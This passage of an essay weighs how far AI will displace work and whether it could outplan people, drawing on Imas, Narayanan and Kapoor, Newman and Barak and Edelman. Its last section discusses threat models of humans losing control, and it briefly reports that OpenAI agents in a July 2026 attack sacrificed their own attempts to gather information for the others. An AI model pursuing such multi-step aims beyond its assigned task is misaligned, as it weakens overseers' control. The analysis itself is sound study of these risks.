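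He expects AI to make most goods cheap, as tractors did with food, and people to spend more on what he calls the relational sector, where part of a product's value is that a human provided it. He includes nurses, teachers, therapists, cooks, tailors and performers in this sector. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

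Imas also has experimental evidence that people want things partly because others can't have them. In one experiment with Kristóf Madarász, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product after learning that the experimenters would randomly exclude some participants from getting it. In another, with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated print only 21% more, apparently because they felt that a machine could always make another.

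Imas limits these claims about where people will spend money and find work. He accepts that workers' total share of income may fall, as long as it doesn't fall to zero. He also thinks the prospects are worse for poor countries, whose economies depend on making standard goods for rich ones.

One objection is that people may not want much of this human touch. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, compares the demand for human-made goods to tourists buying wood carvings on their honeymoon, and considers it a negligible part of the world economy. theahura argues that people buy what they need without asking who made it, and that most would choose a good pizza over an authentic one. This is a fair point about objects, but less so about care. Imas counts nearly 50 million American workers in the relational sector, a number that is so high mostly because he includes education, care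 and hospitality. But nobody has measured how many of their customers would accept a capable machine, so the figure is an upper limit on the jobs that this preference protects today.

Tastes may also change. The bidders in the print experiment grew up when people made almost all art, and people who grow up with AI tutors and companions may value human ones less. Imas cites Starbucks, which brought back baristas and handwritten cups after automation had disappointing results, but those customers remember coffee shops with more staff.

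A reply under the essay, evidently from the economist Philip Trammell, raises a harder problem. The rich have always spent more than the poor on human performers, yet people today spend almost nothing on performers despite being hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages. Trammell's explanation is that people keep inventing new things to buy. A medieval lord who wanted music in the evening had to pay a musician, but people today can play a recording. Advanced AI would presumably invent new products even faster.

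Imas answers that households chose factory goods over craft because they had little money, and would return to human work once factory goods cost almost nothing. His spending data can't settle the question, because they compare rich and poor people choosing from the same products, while Trammell is asking what happens when the range of products changes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the same doubt with both men when he asked whether people serving other people could ever be a big part of the economy.

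Even if Imas is right about demand, relational jobs might be hard to get. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* suggests that they would go to people with the right relationships. A shy person who is good at accounting can earn a living today, but would have less to offer in an economy that mostly pays people for their company.

### Dependence, breadth and feedback

Chess-playing machines did not upend society because nothing else depended on chess. Much other work did depend on arithmetic, but automating arithmetic did not upend society either, because people still planned the calculations. Code is as widely needed as arithmetic, but a coding agent can also do much of the planning.

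Breadth matters because people displaced by automation usually move to work the machine can't do. A farm worker replaced by a tractor could take a factory job because the tractor couldn't assemble cars. theahura argues that people would lose this option if AI could do everything better than they can, because AI would also be better at any new jobs it created and would take those too.

The argument assumes that whoever does a job better ends up doing it, but that is not always so. Some customers want a person, and some laws require one. Computing power could also be scarce. If data centre owners can earn more from designing drugs than from answering a hotel's telephone, a person may keep the hotel job despite being worse at it. None of this guarantees good pay. If AI could still answer the telephone for a dollar an hour, the hotel would have little reason to pay a person much more than that.

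Feedback magnifies the effects of the other conditions. AlphaZero's games improved only its chess, but when a language model helps to build its successor, the gains can appear in translation, mathematics and hacking at once, because the same system does all three. AI research could therefore change society more than any other skill in the table, although few people outside the laboratories would buy it directly. The size of the change depends on whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating.

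### Is most work like chess?

Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is a misleading guide because people are limited in different ways at different tasks. Narayanan listed three such limits, with examples, in his World Bank talk on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Most of the reasoning is in the essay.

*Computational limits* hold people back at chess. A player can't examine enough positions before the clock runs out, so a faster machine wins easily.

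*Intrinsic limits* come from the task itself. Narayanan gives the example of writing. Some results depend so much on chance, or presumably on readers who want different things, that nobody can do much better than a skilled person already does.

*Knowledge limits* apply in fields such as medical research. Nobody knows whether a new drug works until patients have taken it, so an AI system, however fast, still has to wait for the trial results.

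Faster calculation removes only the computational limit on performance, and "AI as Normal Technology" argues that most tasks, unlike chess, aren't limited mainly by computation. When part of a job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for that part and keep control of the whole system.

The theory predicts that machines will far surpass people in only a few kinds of mental work, but Newman expects them to do so in many more. He argues that machines surpass people most easily at tasks for which evolution left people poorly equipped. Our ancestors didn't need to multiply long numbers to survive, so the brain does it very inefficiently, using a vast amount of machinery. Chess suits people better because it rewards recognising patterns, which explains why machines have a smaller lead in chess than in arithmetic.

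Newman realised that his essay had restated Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easy to make computers perform at adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Seeing and moving feel effortless to people because these skills evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while logic feels hard because it is recent and people are bad at it.

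Newman sees no reason why human ability should be close to the limit of what is possible at anything. Engineers aren't limited to flesh, as evolution was, and a racing car is faster than a cheetah. Early in 2025, he wrote that AI was turning more and more tasks into something like chess, and his main exception was a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's best model cost about $2,900 per puzzle, while he usually saw the idea in five to ten seconds. That exception lasted about a year, until Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents a puzzle, according to Zvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

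Language is harder for Newman's theory to explain. Evolution is more likely to have prepared people for talking to one another than for any other skill, yet machines have beaten expert persuaders. His theory still holds because the AI won through speed and volume, and Newman thinks machines usually win by finding a new method rather than by improving on ours.

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor point to protein structure and theorem proving. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, which biologists wanted to predict from the chain. For years, scores on the hardest proteins in the field's main contest stayed at around 40 out of 100, until DeepMind's AlphaFold came close to 90 in 2020. Models have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The critics conclude that people in both fields had mistaken the limit of human ability for a limit set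 by nature.

This is true, but AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over half a century, so people had already done the slow experiments. Proving a theorem requires no experiments, which makes mathematics unusually like chess. Neither example shows that a machine can make drug trials unnecessary.

Both examples show how hard it is to tell in advance which limit applies. In 2015 a careful biologist might well have said that too little was known about protein folding to predict it. A real limit can also leave a lot of room for improvement. If one drug candidate in ten passes its trials, researchers need ten attempts on average for each success. An AI that chose candidates well enough for one in five to pass would halve that number without shortening any trial.

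### The part that does not speed up

Most jobs mix tasks with different limits, so a machine may speed up one part enormously and leave another alone. Amdahl's law, which also applies to AI research, gives the effect on the whole job:

speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of working time the machine affects, and k is how many times faster it makes that share. Suppose a report takes ten hours, and AI does six hours of the work ten times faster. Those six hours shrink to 36 minutes, but the other four remain, so the report takes 4 hours and 36 minutes, which is about 2.2 times faster overall. Even if AI did its share instantly, the report would still take four hours, so the overall speedup could never exceed 2.5 times.

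Making a machine faster at the tasks it already does brings smaller and smaller gains. If those tasks take up 60% of the working time, doing them 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 2.2 to 2.5 times. If the machine stays 10 times faster but takes on tasks that fill 90% of the time, the overall speed-up rises from 2.2 to 5.3 times.

The same arithmetic gives employers a strong reason to remove the last human step. If a machine does 99% of a job a thousand times faster, the whole job runs about 91 times faster. If it does the final 1% at that speed too, the whole job runs a thousand times faster. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call this an "ever-present temptation" and expect the risk of expensive mistakes to limit it. That risk may deter a company that pays for its own mistakes, but it is a weaker deterrent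 when somebody else suffers the damage, as Hugging Face did.

Automation's effect on pay depends on which part of a job the machine takes over. Imas summarises work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who separate the expert tasks in a job from the rest. Accounting software took over the simple part of bookkeeping, so the remaining work became more specialised and better paid, and fewer people were qualified to do it. Inventory systems took over the difficult part of warehouse work, which opened the job to more people and lowered the wage.

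Four things do most to determine how much of a job is left for people.

*Reliability* is a problem for AI in almost every job. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and can't do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish, even customer support. The evidence from 2026 mostly supports his view, since OpenAI's research agents still needed frequent help with longer tasks. But if a company needs only one person to supervise AI doing work that ten people used to do, nine people lose their jobs even though the work is not fully automated.

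*Learning on the job* was on Newman's list of things AI couldn't do, and it has changed less than most of that list. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman estimate that a worker takes in about two million tokens of text and speech a year. They expected future models to train on about a trillion, which would take a person 500,000 years at that rate. (Their essay says five million, apparently a slip.) They infer that a model's basic abilities are mostly fixed before it starts work. Sumner's project in May 2026 fits that description. His agents stopped writing useless code when he added a rule to their instructions, but the rule did not become part of the model, so somebody would have to supply it again for the next project.

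*Physical work* still shows Moravec's paradox most clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the sociologist Karen Levy's observation that truck drivers also inspect and repair the truck, secure the load, guard it, and deal with customers and paperwork. A truck that drives itself on the motorway does none of these other tasks. theahura wrote in September 2026 that the world's capital was pouring into robotics and that major advances were constant, but offered no measurements, so these claims are poor evidence of how soon robots will be useful in ordinary buildings.

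*Accountability* doesn't depend on the machine's skill. When OpenAI found errors in its mathematical manuscripts, the company had to withdraw them, because a model has no reputation to lose and nobody can sue it. This will remain true as models improve, unless the law changes. According to Thompson, radiologists' employment and wages are still rising, and one reason may be that somebody has to answer for the diagnosis. But accountability could preserve far fewer jobs than it seems to, because one doctor can sign a hundred reports as easily as ten if nobody checks how carefully the doctor read them.

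### Does better strategy win?

Long-range planning may matter most for whether people keep control of machines. People who fear losing control often picture a machine that plans many moves further ahead than its human opponents, as a chess engine does. Barak and Edelman argue that this advantage would be much smaller in the real world than in chess.

Their main reason is unpredictability. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule, but its advantage shrinks with each further day, and far enough ahead neither does better than the seasonal average. They think the same is true of companies and countries, where events depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict, so beyond some point extra intelligence stops helping.

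They also doubt that engineers could train such a planner easily. A program that receives its reward only at the end of a long series of steps learns nothing from attempts that fail along the way. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, an attempt of 20 steps succeeds 36% of the time (0.95^20), and one of 100 steps succeeds 0.6% of the time. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try a different move, but a company can't go back a year and try a different decision.

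Barak and Edelman then imagine two firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect little difference between the two, because most of the benefit would come from AI engineers, which both firms have. For people to lose control, a machine with long-term goals would have to beat people who also had powerful AI, not just people working alone.

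Their evidence is the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Those who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored 1.2 above. The executives earned three times as much as the doctors, so companies evidently pay for something besides raw intelligence. This evidence is weaker than it looks because medical schools, unlike boards of directors, select by examination, and because small differences among people reveal little about a machine that might be far outside the human range.

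An AI executive might not need better strategy to win, either. If it were only as good as a human executive but could make a thousand decisions in the time a person makes one, and follow up on all of them, the human-run firm could lose because it was slower. A commenter on the essay also objected that the machine would need to find only one plan that people failed to anticipate.

Barak and Edelman thought that an AI programmer trained on separate tasks would have no reason to accept a low score on one task in order to gain on later ones. In the July 2026 attack, some of OpenAI's agents made a similar sacrifice when they gave up their own attempts so they could collect information for the others. They planned over days, not years, and always in connection with the same test, which is far from a plot to take over the world. But their behavior suggests that training on short tasks does not reliably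 keep a system's aims short-term.

The evidence on everyday planning still supports Barak and Edelman, since people at OpenAI still set the research priorities. But they don't think a world where people do the planning is safe. They expect AI to surpass people at hacking and at much of engineering and science, and they point out that Joseph Stalin once controlled nuclear weapons. A ruler with a million AI engineers could be dangerous without AI to supply the strategy.
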